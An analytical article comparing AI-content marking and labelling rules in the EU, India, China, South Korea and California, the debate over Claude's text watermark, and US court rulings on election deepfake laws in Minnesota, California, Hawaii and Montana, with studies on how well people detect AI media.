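The Act's exceptions for toolmakers depend on the phrases "assistive function for standard editing" and "substantially alter". The Commission's guidelines do not define "assistive", but they explain standard editing as preparing existing content for publication without generating anything new. Editing goes beyond that if it materially affects the content's "meaning, style or intent". An alteration is substantial if the system has "manipulated significantly" the input or its semantics. This definition replaces "substantially" with "significantly" and leaves the answer to a case-by-case assessment.

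The Commission's examples are more useful than the definitions. The Commission exempts spelling correction, noise reduction, minor crops, removing dust spots and red eyes, and converting a black-and-white film to colour. It requires a mark for summaries of text, for changes to a person's body shape, and for adding or removing people or objects where this changes what a picture means. The pistol in Meding and Sorge's example therefore needs a mark, however few pixels it changes. This is the result they wanted, and the Commission reached it without any change to the Act.

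It is still unclear whether photos made with Google's Best Take need a mark. The guidelines require one for "face replacement", which most naturally means putting one person's face on another, whereas Best Take swaps in the same person's face from a few seconds earlier. They also require one for composites that modify "the representation of persons", which fits the feature better. The same doubt applies to the photograph in which AI sharpening made a politician taking a menu appear to take an envelope. The guidelines exempt "sharpening for enhanced clarity" but not edits that change an image's meaning, and this edit both sharpens the image and changes its meaning.

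The guidance is less clear for writers than for photographers. "Minor stylistic polishing" needs no mark if it leaves the style unchanged, and rewriting needs one if it changes style, structure and meaning. If a job applicant asks a chatbot to make a stiff cover letter friendlier, almost any edit will change the style, so whether the letter needs a mark depends on how much change counts as "minor".

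The Commission is less consistent about translation. It lists AI translation of text among the edits that need no mark. But it also lists an AI-supported translation of a human-written article among the texts that publishers need not label because a person has reviewed them. This implies that the same translation would count as AI-manipulated text without review, so a news site could have to label an unreviewed translation that the toolmaker did not have to mark.

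The guidance widened the law on one point. The Act's definition of a deepfake covers content that resembles "existing" persons, objects, places or events. The Commission reads this to include things that could plausibly exist, so a realistic portrait of a woman who does not exist can qualify. It reasons that such pictures can also deceive, which is true, since a fake eyewitness need not resemble a real person. But few publishers who read only the statute would guess that such a portrait may need a label. The Commission excludes plainly impossible content, such as a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower.

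The guidelines resolved the uncertainty about routine retouching with a list that a photographer can check in a minute. Rewriting, translation and invented scenes remain uncertain, because the answer depends on what "minor", "style" and "plausibly" mean. The guidelines are still an improvement, since most edits are routine, but the people left guessing are often those doing the most expressive work.

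### Satire and reviewed articles

Makers of deepfakes in "evidently" artistic, satirical or fictional works must still disclose the use of AI, but may do so in a way that does not spoil the work. The Commission interprets this category strictly. If the audience might be unsure whether something is satire, it needs the standard label. The Commission treats a work that both informs and entertains as informative. Documentaries and advertisements may qualify for the exception, depending on the situation.

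A campaign parody like Kohls's video of Kamala Harris would therefore need some disclosure of AI in the EU, although a US court found that his labelled videos fall outside Minnesota's law. This would change little for him, since he already labels them. The rule is harder on deadpan satire, which depends on the audience briefly believing it, because a more convincing pretence makes it harder to claim that the satire is evident. A comedian can strengthen that claim by publishing in a venue known for comedy, since the Commission counts the place of publication as evidence, but an independent satirist posting to a general social network can't rely on this.

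Publishers do not have to label text if a human has reviewed it or an editor controls it, and if someone holds editorial responsibility. At a minimum, the Commission requires a person with relevant knowledge to examine the substance, including the facts, and not just the grammar. The exemption lapses if an AI system makes substantive changes to the text after approval. The responsible person, company or editorial function must also publish their identity and contact details.

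A newspaper already does most of what the exception requires, but someone who earns a living from a one-person newsletter on local politics may not. Suppose she asks a chatbot to draft an article about a dispute over the town's water supply, then checks every claim against the council's minutes. She has probably done enough, but the requirement of "relevant knowledge and professional judgement" leaves room for an official to disagree. If she writes under a pseudonym, she must also decide whether giving only the title "editor" and an email address meets the contact rule. Her simplest course is to add the label, even though she has done the kind of checking the exception is meant to encourage. Someone who writes fantasy novels with AI does not face this decision, because novels do not inform the public on matters of public interest.

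### The code of practice

The Commission's other tool is a voluntary code, announced on 10 June in *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (European Commission, 2026). According to the European Commission (2026), following it "provides legal certainty". Authorities will check whether signatories keep to the code's measures instead of asking each one to justify its own methods, and may treat compliance as a reason to reduce a fine. Companies that do not sign must show compliance by other means. The guidelines suggest that these companies compare their own measures with the code's, and warn that they may receive more requests for information.

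The code gives companies a clear rule, but a more demanding one than the guidelines. The guidelines let a provider use a single marking technique if it is effective, interoperable, robust and reliable enough, while the code generally requires several layers of marking, according to Faegre Drinker. Its terms also include a ban on users removing the marks, according to the analyst Ben Thompson's summary. GeekWire reports that about 190 organisations signed the code, 82 of which signed the part on marking, including Google, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Anthropic.

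A large AI company may be able to add the extra marking cheaply and avoid arguments over "robust" and "reliable". A small developer has to choose between building several layers of marking and preparing to defend using only one. The code has therefore reduced uncertainty mostly for companies with the engineers to follow it.

### India, China, South Korea and California

Other governments have drawn the boundary differently. The table compares the main duties to mark or label content.

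| Law | Who must act | Content covered | Minor edits | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50(2) | Makers of AI systems | Images, audio, video, text | Exempt if "standard" or not substantial | 2 August 2026; 2 December for older systems |
| India | Online platforms, including those that offer AI tools | Audio and visual content that passes for real | Exempt if "routine or good-faith" and the meaning survives | 20 February 2026 |
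| China | AI services, platforms, people who post | Text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes | No general exemption | 1 September 2025 |
| South Korea | AI businesses | Output of generative AI, with a stricter rule for deepfakes | No general exemption in the Act | 22 January 2026 |
| California | AI makers with over a million monthly users | Images, video, audio | No general exemption | 2 August 2026 |

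India's rules changed the most between draft and final text. In October 2025 its Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology proposed to regulate "synthetically generated information", which it defined as anything a computer had created or altered so that it "reasonably appears to be authentic or true". That definition covered retouched wedding portraits and neatly formatted letters. Labels would have had to fill at least a tenth of the screen, or the first tenth of a recording.

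The ministry's final rules, notified in February 2026, cover only audio and visual material that seems real and shows a person or event that viewers would probably be unable to tell from a genuine one. They exclude routine or good-faith editing, such as colour adjustment, noise reduction and compression, if it does not materially distort the original. They also exclude the ordinary preparation of documents, teaching materials and research outputs, unless someone uses it to create a false record. The ministry dropped the fixed label size and asked instead for a prominent label.

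Consultation improved the Indian definition, and its exclusion for research outputs is unusual. But the term "good-faith" is still a weak point, because it describes the editor's state of mind, which a platform usually cannot tell from the video. The same amendment cut the time for acting on a complaint about an intimate image from 24 hours to two, and the time for obeying a removal order from a court or the government from 36 hours to three, which is too short for a platform to investigate an editor's motives.

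China's internet regulator and three other agencies issued wider labelling measures, which cover any text, image, sound, video or virtual scene that AI has generated or synthesised, whether or not it looks real. AI services must add a hidden label to the file's metadata. They must also add a visible or audible label for certain services, including chatbots, voice cloning, face generation and others that generate or "significantly" change content. A photo-editing company therefore has to decide how much change counts, as it does in Europe.

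The Chinese measures differ most in how they handle uncertainty. A platform that finds a hidden label must tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If it finds no label but the user declares the use of AI, it must describe the content as possibly AI-generated. If it detects only traces of AI, it must describe the content as suspected of being AI-generated. When the evidence is weak, a graded notice is more accurate than a single label. But if an illustrator's hand-painted work triggers the detector, the platform may label it "suspected", and even that hedged label can hurt her.

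South Korea's AI Basic Act requires businesses that offer generative AI to label its output. Labels on realistic fake sound, images and video must be clearly recognisable, though artistic works may carry them in a way that does not interfere with enjoying the work. Film studios and advertisers had worried about whether they were covered. The science ministry's guidelines place the duty on businesses that provide AI products and services, so a director who uses an AI tool to make a film does not have to label the film under the Act. Clarifying who is covered can remove more uncertainty than a long list of edits. The ministry also promised not to impose fines, which can reach 30 million won (roughly $20,000), for at least a year while companies adapt.

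California passed SB 942 in 2024 and amended it in 2025 with AB 853, which postponed its start to the day the EU's duties begin. The law covers AI systems that are publicly accessible in the state and have more than a million monthly users. Their makers must put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio the systems create or alter, offer users a visible one, and provide a free detection tool. From 2027, large platforms must preserve and display such information, and from 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must offer users the option to embed it.

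The law does not exempt standard editing, but it does not cover text, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, which puts the penalty at $5,000 per violation. Only makers of large AI systems currently have to comply, so an individual photographer can ignore the statute, although her pictures may still carry a hidden mark. The user threshold and the list of covered media are fairly clear, but the threshold also lets a maker of fake audio avoid the law by choosing a small tool.

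### The dispute over Claude's text watermark

The most public argument about going further than the law requires began in August 2026, when Anthropic announced that new Claude models would watermark the text they write. *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes the method, a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. A language model writes one word at a time and often has several good options for the next one. After "The weather today was cold and", it might continue with "overcast" or "grey", and a random number normally determines which one it uses. The watermark replaces that random number with one calculated from a secret key and the preceding words.

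A simplified example shows why Anthropic can detect the pattern but readers can't. Suppose "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely. The key gives each word a number between 0 and 1 that looks random, and the model picks the word with the higher number. The model still picks each word half the time, but the numbers of the words it picks average 2/3, whereas those of words a person chose without the key would average 1/2. In a text with 100 such choices, chance alone moves the average by only about 0.03, so a result near 0.67 is strong evidence that Claude was involved. If a person wrote 95 of the 100 words and Claude corrected five, the expected average is about 0.508, which nobody could distinguish from chance.

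Stan (2026) argued in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* that Anthropic's watermark exceeds the law. The Act exempts grammar correction, but the mark could appear on text that Claude had only proofread. By contrast, she noted, an article written entirely by AI needs no visible label if a named person reviews it. Anthropic replied a day later that a light proofread might leave too few of Claude's words for the mark to register. This is plausible for corrections to commas and spelling, which change few words, but not for a request to smooth the prose throughout.

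Anthropic confirms that its watermark covers translations because Claude chooses every word, although the European Commission exempts translations from marking. The company also applies the watermark worldwide because, it says, it does not yet have a durable way to limit it by region. Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026) quotes James Padolsey, a software developer, who called the approach "broader than the law's minimum requirement". He argued that it would cast suspicion on people who use AI for help while doing little to stop deliberate deceivers, who can have another tool rewrite the text.

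John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, made a more fundamental objection. He argued that no two synonyms mean the same thing, so letting a secret key influence word choice must make the writing worse. He dismissed Google's evidence from about 20 million Gemini responses, in which the share that users rated thumbs-up differed by 0.01% between watermarked and ordinary text, and the share rated thumbs-down by 0.02%. Gruber wrote that users do not click a button because a chatbot chose bananas over pineapple. He is right that the measure is crude, though Anthropic also cites a study in which people compared answers side by side and saw no difference in quality. His claim also assumes that the model would otherwise pick its best word, but even without a watermark it chooses at random among good candidates.

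Gruber also complained that Claude would mark private conversations that nobody else will read. This is mostly an objection to the Act, which makes toolmakers mark synthetic text whether or not anyone publishes it, apart from narrow exceptions such as internal industrial documents. The publisher's separate duty applies only to published text.

Supporters of marking text point out that copying a paragraph strips out any metadata, so a mark that must survive copying has to be in the words. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a Euractiv report in which Kalina Bontcheva, a University of Sheffield professor who co-chaired the drafting of the code, said that marking reduces quality only in very short texts. After discussions with major providers, the drafters set the limit at 200 tokens, or about 150 words. Anthropic says its mark contains nothing that identifies a user. Commercial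 detectors instead look for telltale phrases, which human writers also use.

A common rule also solves a commercial problem, because a company may lose customers if it marks its text and its competitors do not. Search Engine Journal reported that OpenAI had abandoned plans for text watermarking in 2024, after almost 30% of ChatGPT users in a company survey said they would use the product less with a watermark. The survey measured intentions, not behaviour, but it suggests that some lawful users would rather avoid a tool that watermarks its text.

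Anthropic went beyond the guidelines on translations and outside the EU. It is harder to establish whether legal uncertainty caused this, because the company's stated reasons are technical. A watermark that works inside the model applies to whatever the model writes, and adding exemptions would mean sorting requests into minor and substantial edits. The vague wording also makes that sorting legally risky, since wrongly leaving out a mark could lead to a fine, while adding an unnecessary one breaks no rule. Even a company that could build the filter would therefore have little legal reason to use it. The available evidence suggests that both engineering constraints and the law's vague exceptions contributed to the extra marking.

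According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the company had extended the watermark to older models by early December, but its text detector was still in private preview for regulators, media, researchers, schools and other approved organisations. The Commission's guidelines call for detection to be available to people who may encounter the content. Anthropic may therefore be exceeding the guidelines on marking but falling short of them on access to detection.

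The law firm Holland & Hart's *Claude Leaves a Mark* warns lawyers that Claude's watermark shows that Claude processed a text, not that Claude wrote it. Anthropic gives users the same caution. A student who writes an essay in Polish and has Claude translate it may hand in a text that her university can flag but that she cannot check for the watermark herself, even though the European Commission lists translation as an edit that needs no mark.

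## Tests of what a reasonable viewer would believe

Many American deepfake bans cover only content realistic enough to deceive a reasonable person, whereas toolmakers' duties to mark AI output apply whether or not the output fools anyone. This limit on the bans is meant to exempt cartoons, obvious jokes and clumsy montages. But it also requires speakers to predict how strangers will react, which may depend on things outside the file, such as a caption.

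Minnesota's election deepfake law has no exemption for parody. A satirist who mocks a candidate in October usually meets the law's other conditions, so whether the satirist has committed a crime depends on whether the clip is realistic enough for a reasonable viewer to believe. According to FindLaw, a first offence carries up to 90 days in jail and a $1,000 fine, and a repeat offence within five years carries up to five years in prison. State and local candidates who break the law also lose their nomination or office.

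### One video with two answers

Christopher Kohls's parody of Kamala Harris was a mock campaign advertisement in which an imitation of her voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Petition for Rehearing En Banc* (2026), which his lawyers filed, says that the word "PARODY" appeared in the video's title on YouTube but not in the video itself. The video drew more than 100 million views. Mary Franson, a Republican legislator, reposted Elon Musk's unlabelled copy.

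Kohls and Franson sued Minnesota in September 2024 and asked for a preliminary injunction to stop the state from enforcing the law during the case. A federal judge refused, and the Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit upheld the refusal in *Kohls v. Ellison* on 9 February 2026. Chief Judge Steven Colloton distinguished the two posts because only one had a label telling viewers not to take the statements as fact. He reasoned that without the label, a reasonable person could believe that Harris had really said those things.

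Colloton borrowed his test for the label from *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co.* (1990), a Supreme Court defamation case about when readers can take a statement as fact. Kohls's lawyers object that Minnesota's definition concerns how realistic a recording is, and that a written title cannot change how a voice sounds. Their reading fits the grammar of the definition, but a reasonable viewer takes a video's title into account, as the court did. The court's reading protects more speech, but it also means that a video can become a deepfake when someone copies it without the title.

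The ruling also exposes a problem with the law's original 2023 wording, which the court quoted and which covered anyone who "knows or reasonably should know" that an item is a deepfake. If a reasonable person would believe the clip, it is hard to see how someone sharing it reasonably should know that it is fake, unless they have extra information, such as having seen the original label. The current text instead requires knowledge or reckless disregard, which better protects a person who shares Musk's copy in good faith. It does not protect someone who knows the clip is a joke and assumes everyone else will know too.

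### Why neither plaintiff got an injunction

The court held that Kohls lacked standing because a law that did not cover his videos could not injure him. Kohls also argued that the law would discourage other people from sharing his work and reduce his income. According to the extracts on The Volokh Conspiracy, the court replied that the video "was retweeted over 240 thousand times" and that Kohls had no evidence that anyone had refrained from sharing his work or that he had lost money. The court would not assume that some users might decline to share a video because of a Minnesota law.

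It is reasonable to ask for evidence that the law deterred people from sharing Kohls's videos, but that evidence is hard to get because people who decide not to share a video leave no record of the decision. Kohls could have looked for followers willing to swear that the law had stopped them, or compared sharing in Minnesota with sharing in similar states. The large number of retweets is weaker evidence than it seems, because it doesn't show how many there would have been without the law. The court left the matter open, and the trial judge may consider new evidence on Kohls's standing.

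Franson had standing but lost her bid to block the law during the lawsuit because she had waited 16 months to sue. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) quotes the court's remark that her delay undercut the "sense of urgency" normally behind such a request. She had voted for the law in 2023, and the trial judge found that she had been sharing arguably covered material as early as 2021. Franson answered that the legislature had amended the law in July 2024, but the court said the amendments changed only its timing and penalties.

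The amendments did not change what the law banned, but they increased its deterrent effect on Franson by adding loss of office as a penalty, which matters more to a sitting legislator than a $1,000 fine. In the formula given earlier, the chance of losing a case stayed the same while the penalty rose sharply. A politician who had reasonably ignored the original law could therefore have reason to fear the amended one.

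Her lawyers also argued that delay should matter only when it has made the harm impossible to prevent. They cited a case in which a student gymnast sought to have a university team reinstated only after most of the coaches and gymnasts had left. By contrast, an injunction in 2026 would still have protected Franson's next post. The Eighth Circuit nevertheless denied a rehearing. Franson can still seek a permanent injunction, which the court said involves different considerations. In September 2026 a judge gave a similar reason for refusing xAI an injunction against the state's nudification ban, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). The appeals court later blocked that law.

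### Suing before anyone enforces the law

*Laird v. Tatum* (1972) is one of two Supreme Court cases that set the main rules for challenging a speech law before anyone uses it against the challenger. Political activists objected to the US Army's surveillance of civilian politics, saying that the existence of this surveillance discouraged them from speaking. The Court accepted that government action can violate the First Amendment by deterring speech, even without directly banning it. But the activists lost because feeling deterred was not enough without a specific present harm or the threat of a specific future one.

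In *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), the Supreme Court considered when a threat of prosecution is specific enough for a speaker to sue. Ohio made it a crime to publish knowingly false statements about candidates. An anti-abortion group planned a billboard accusing Congressman Steven Driehaus of voting for taxpayer-funded abortion, and he complained to the state elections commission. A commission panel found probable cause that the group had broken the law. The Court unanimously let the group sue because it intended to engage in speech that the Constitution arguably protects and the law arguably prohibits, and it faced a credible threat of prosecution.

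The group insisted that its accusation was true, so by its own account it would not have broken the law. The Court held that a plaintiff need not "confess that he will in fact violate that law". This principle should matter to satirists, who will normally say that no reasonable person could believe their videos. If they had to admit to making deceptive deepfakes before they could sue, few would sue.

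Kohls's lawyers argue that the Eighth Circuit ignored this rule by asking whether the law actually covered his video instead of whether it arguably did. They trace the stricter approach to the same court's 2022 decision in *Christian Action League v. Freeman* and cite six other federal appeals courts that ask only whether coverage is arguable. The Ninth Circuit's version of that rule helped the Babylon Bee, a satirical website, challenge Hawaii's law. The criticism is persuasive because politicians and fact-checkers had publicly treated Kohls's video as deceptive and the statute does not mention labels, so coverage was at least arguable. But unlike the Ohio group, Kohls had not faced an official finding against him in Minnesota.

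A narrow judicial reading protects satirists' speech, but it can also end the lawsuit that would have given them an enforceable order. A prosecutor who charged the maker of a labelled parody would have to overcome a federal appeals court's reading of the statute. But criminal cases under the law go to state courts, which do not have to follow that reading, and only the Minnesota Supreme Court can settle what the statute means. MediaPost's *Political Commentator, Lawmaker Press Challenge To Minnesota's 'Deep Fake' Ban* reports that county and city attorneys, the person depicted and candidates whom the images are likely to injure can enforce the law, as well as the attorney general. The ruling therefore makes a labelled satirist less likely to lose in court, but it does not remove the cost of defending a case.

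Kohls's lawyers make a weaker argument when they warn that Minnesota could amend the law to cover labelled parody. Any legislature can amend its laws, and Kohls could sue if Minnesota did. Standing rules also usefully keep judges from striking down laws, including those that mostly stop real deception, on the basis of imagined cases.

Whether a plaintiff has standing can depend on what the state argues. According to Cheddar's *Elon Musk's X sues to overturn Minnesota political deepfakes ban*, the attorney general's office argues that the deepfake law contains limits that protect satire and parody, which makes the threat of enforcement against Kohls look less credible. The state took the opposite position in a case about a law against knowingly false statements meant to stop people voting. The Minnesota Voters Alliance, an election group, wanted to keep saying that felons still under supervision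 cannot vote. The state argued that the First Amendment did not protect the group's past statements, and a county filed a counterclaim against the group.

In August 2026, another panel of the Eighth Circuit found that the Minnesota Voters Alliance had standing, even though its members had not stopped speaking and reported only "trepidation". Judge Stras (2026), in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Ellison*, called the test for standing "lenient" and "forgiving". The counterclaim explains much of the difference in outcome from Kohls's case. But the two rulings also give governments an incentive to promise a narrow reading of the law until the lawsuit fails, even though that promise may not bind a later prosecutor.

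### X Corp.'s challenge

X Corp., Musk's social media company, sued over the same Minnesota law in April 2025. In its complaint, X called the law "vague and unintelligible" and predicted that platforms would respond with "blanket censorship", as reported in MediaPost's *Musk's X Corp. Sues Minnesota Over Deep Fake Law*. X also relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. The judge paused the constitutional claims until the Kohls appeal was over but let the Section 230 claim proceed, according to Internet Cases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025).

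In December 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino ruled that X lacked standing for that claim too. According to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*, she reasoned that the crime requires an intent to injure a candidate or influence an election, and that X had not shown it ever distributed deepfakes with that intent. X's lawyer admitted this at the hearing. Provinzino described the company as "agnostic" about why users post deepfakes, and said it left most moderation to comments and user-written notes.

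X's claim therefore failed because the company professed neutrality, much as Kohls's had failed because of his parody label. That neutrality also casts doubt on the prediction of blanket censorship, since a company that relies on its users' comments to address deepfakes does not appear to be removing them out of fear. A more cautious platform might behave differently, but it would have to show that it did.

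X has since amended its complaint. The attorney general has asked the judge to dismiss it, arguing that X still has not shown a credible threat of prosecution, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's updated case page, *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), reports that the Kohls case is on hold for possible coordination with X's. The appeals rulings in the Kohls litigation and the Section 230 decision did not settle whether Minnesota's law violates the First Amendment. Kohls has already won a First Amendment challenge to California's election deepfake law.

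### When a clip loses its label

Under the Eighth Circuit's approach, the reasonable viewer sees a particular post. The approach is fair to the maker, who does not become liable because a stranger removes a label. It is also fairly easy to apply when the title disappears entirely, as it did in Musk's copy, but harder in other cases.

If Kohls had put "PARODY" in small letters along the bottom of his video, a phone app that crops wide videos into vertical ones might have cut the word off without the user noticing. Someone might also post only the last ten seconds of a video that is labeled only at the start. In both cases, the person sharing the clip may have seen the label and assume it is still there. Minnesota's law does not specify whether the reasonable viewer reads small print, watches to the end or clicks through to the original post.

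The audience also matters. Franson said that she shared such videos with "constituents, colleagues, and ideological allies", many of whom would probably recognise a joke about Harris, but a stranger who found the clip through a search might not. The statute refers to "a reasonable person" rather than the post's likely audience, which suggests one standard for everyone. But a court that counts the title as context could also count the account's reputation for comedy, which would help an established satirist more than a newcomer with the same joke.

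### How well people recognise AI content

Experiments can test what viewers believe, but the Minnesota court received little usable evidence about that. The state filed two expert declarations arguing that free speech alone could not counteract deepfakes. The judge excluded one of them, by Professor Jeff Hancock, because it cited a journal article that ChatGPT had invented.

Published studies mostly find that people do only a little better than guessing. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca et al., 2025) analysed an online quiz in which more than 12,500 people made about 287,000 judgements on real and AI-generated images, 62% of them correct. People did best on portraits and worst on landscapes, which is mildly reassuring about laws on fake candidates but not about laws that cover fake scenes of polling stations or disasters.

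Voices are harder to judge. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), listeners thought an AI clone and the real speaker were the same person about 80% of the time. They correctly identified AI voices as AI-generated only about 60% of the time.

In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan and colleagues (2025) compared clones of real people's voices with generic voices that AI had generated from scratch. Listeners judged 58% of the clones, 41% of the generic AI voices and 62% of the real human voices to be human. If a court took "a reasonable person would believe" to mean that more than half of listeners would, the clones would meet the test and the generic voices would not. Even the real recordings would pass by only twelve points. A satirist could not find out whether a clip met such a test without running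 an experiment.

*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel et al., 2024), a review of 56 papers, estimated an average accuracy of about 57% for video, with a margin of error that included pure guessing. *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh et al., 2024) reported five experiments with 2,215 participants, who judged political speeches more accurately when they could see and hear the speaker than when they only read the words. They seemed to rely more on how something was said than on what was said. This is a problem for satirists who expect absurd words to reveal the joke, because a good voice clone removes many of the cues that listeners use.

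*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026) reports three experiments in which Clark and Lewandowsky showed people deepfake confessions to crimes or other wrongdoing. A warning that the video was fake reduced its influence but did not eliminate it, and some participants relied on the video even though they said they believed the warning. Minnesota's definition depends on what a reasonable viewer would believe, so a labelled fake can fall outside the law and still damage a candidate. That damage gives legislators a reason to regulate labelled content, but doing so would punish speech that viewers know is false.

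These results do not translate directly into law. Participants in most of these studies knew that some items were fake, so they looked for flaws that a person scrolling through a feed might miss. The results therefore probably overstate how well people spot fakes. Participants also usually lacked the title, account name and other context that the Eighth Circuit considered, which may have the opposite effect. The studies also used older generators than those available in late 2026.

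As generators improve, a realism test will cover more clips even if its wording never changes. Public scepticism could have the opposite effect. If most people came to assume that any political video might be AI-generated, a reasonable person might not believe even a perfect forgery, and the law would miss the content it most needs to cover. Courts could avoid this by treating the reasonable person as a fixed legal standard instead of a description of current viewers, but the experiments would then be less useful as evidence.

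### Juries and the reasonable person

Defenders of the test have a good reply to much of this. Juries decide every day whether a driver took reasonable care, whether a defendant reasonably feared an attack and whether a reader would take a statement as fact, and they do not need an exact percentage to do so. They see the post, hear how people reacted to it and apply common sense. Justice Scalia's distinction in *Williams* between an unclear law and a hard question of fact also supports the defenders' view.

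Libel law offers a close precedent for parody. In 1983 the magazine *Hustler* printed a mock advertisement in which the preacher Jerry Falwell described a drunken sexual encounter with his mother. The magazine told readers in small print at the bottom not to take it seriously. A jury rejected Falwell's libel claim because it found that nobody could reasonably understand the advertisement as describing actual facts. The reasonable-reader test worked there as its defenders say it should.

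Falwell's jury nevertheless awarded him damages for emotional distress, and the magazine had to litigate until the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the award in *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988). A large publisher could afford that, but a person running a comedy account might delete the joke instead. Jurors also learn that a clip is fake before they decide whether it would have fooled anyone, which may make the deception seem more obvious than it was. That could help a defendant at trial, but not a speaker deciding whether to post.

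Juries in defamation cases also consider more than realism. A public figure must prove that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded its truth, and the statement must be the kind that damages a reputation. Minnesota's law requires similar knowledge about the deepfake, but a satirist always has it, and the law does not require actual harm. It therefore relies almost entirely on the reasonable-person test to separate parody from crime.

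## Harm standards in election deepfake laws

A legislature can also limit its ban to deepfakes that are likely to do damage. California and Hawaii did this in 2024, and both defined the damage as harm to a candidate's "reputation or electoral prospects". Courts have long experience with damage to reputation from defamation cases. But hurting a candidate's electoral prospects is the ordinary aim of campaigning against them, and an accurate advertisement about a candidate's voting record may lose them more votes than a deepfake does.

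Federal judges have held both laws unconstitutional, in each case finding the harm standard vague. In September 2026 a third judge blocked Montana from enforcing a related law against a political committee, on grounds that only partly overlap with those in the earlier rulings.

### California's AB 2839

The ban applied for 120 days before an election, according to The Washington Times (2025). It covered realistic digital fakes "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. The remedies were civil. State officials and anyone who received the content could ask a court to stop its distribution. Recipients could also sue for damages and legal fees, even if the defendant had only reposted someone else's work.

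Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody of Kamala Harris, challenged California's anti-deepfake law in September 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom had written on X that manipulating a voice as the parody did "should be illegal", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*. The Babylon Bee and humorist Kelly Chang Rickert later joined the case. Judge John Mendez of the Eastern District of California provisionally blocked the law on 2 October 2024 and entered final judgment for the plaintiffs on 29 August 2025.

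Mendez held that AB 2839 violated the First Amendment because it failed strict scrutiny and, independently, that it violated due process because it was vague on its face.

On the first ground, Mendez found that the law discriminated by content, viewpoint and speaker. It singled out topics such as candidates and ballots. It penalised fakes that might harm a candidate but not fakes that might help one. It also let candidates post deepfakes of themselves with a disclaimer, and it exempted broadcasters and websites from damages.

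Because Mendez found that AB 2839 discriminates by viewpoint, the plaintiffs did not have to compare its valid and invalid applications, as *Moody* normally requires. He relied on *Iancu v. Brunetti* (2019), a Supreme Court case about offensive trademarks, to hold that a law that discriminates by viewpoint is invalid even if some of its applications are valid. He added that AB 2839 would regularly reach more protected than unprotected speech.

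### Hawaii's Act 191

Hawaii made it a crime to distribute materially deceptive media "in reckless disregard of the risk" of harming a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, or of "changing the voting behavior of voters". The ban ran from the first working day of February in each even-numbered year until the general election, about nine months. A first offence carried up to 30 days in jail and a $1,000 fine, and a second up to a year and $2,000, according to The Federalist's *In a Big Win for Free Speech, Judge Blocks Hawaii Law Censoring* (2026).

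The Babylon Bee planned to post fake images of Hawaii politicians like the ones it makes of national politicians. Dawn O'Brien, a fellow plaintiff with about 7,500 Facebook followers, wanted to post an AI-generated image of President Donald Trump endorsing Governor Josh Green, a Democrat, and others of Green holding signs such as "Satire and parody require labels". She told the court that she would not post them because she was unwilling to add a disclaimer or risk liability.

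In *Babylon Bee v. Lopez* (2026), Hawaii's lawyers argued that O'Brien faced no real threat of prosecution because she had said she would not post the images. On that reasoning, only people prepared to break the law could challenge it. Judge Shanlyn Park of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii rejected the argument. Courts in the Ninth Circuit, which covers Hawaii, let speakers challenge a law even if they censor themselves to comply with it. Park also gave weight to the state's failure to promise not to prosecute.

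Judge Park ruled on 30 January 2026, three days before the ban was due to resume. She held that Act 191 failed strict scrutiny because it discriminated by content and speaker and was not narrowly tailored. She also found it substantially overbroad and, separately, unconstitutionally vague. On overbreadth, she cited the concession by the state's lawyer that the law covered a private message seen by one person, and the undefined term "digital technology", which could include any alteration of an image.

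Unlike Mendez, Park did not find viewpoint discrimination on the face of the law, since a fake that won votes for a candidate could also change voting behaviour. But she expected discrimination in practice, because no candidate would sue over a fake that had helped them.

### Montana's SB 25

Montana's 2025 law restricts AI-generated deepfakes in political communications during the 60 days before voting begins, and violators can face civil penalties and criminal prosecution, according to *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen* (2026) by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents the plaintiffs. MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026) describes a requirement to put disclaimers on negative advertisements.

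Dan Bartel, a former Republican state legislator, ran a political committee that mailed altered pictures of state legislators. Some legislators were shown holding pride flags and wearing badges with their preferred pronouns, and another was shown pumping ten-dollar bills out of a gas pump. Bartel's lawyers say the images symbolised the legislators' votes. The symbolism is clear in the gas pump picture, but a voter might well believe that a legislator had posed with a pride flag.

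Three candidates complained to the Commissioner of Political Practices, who told the committee he was investigating and set a deadline for its reply. Bartel and the committee sued in May 2026. Just before the August hearing, the commissioner moved to dismiss the complaints because the mailers were satire, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client's AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire*.

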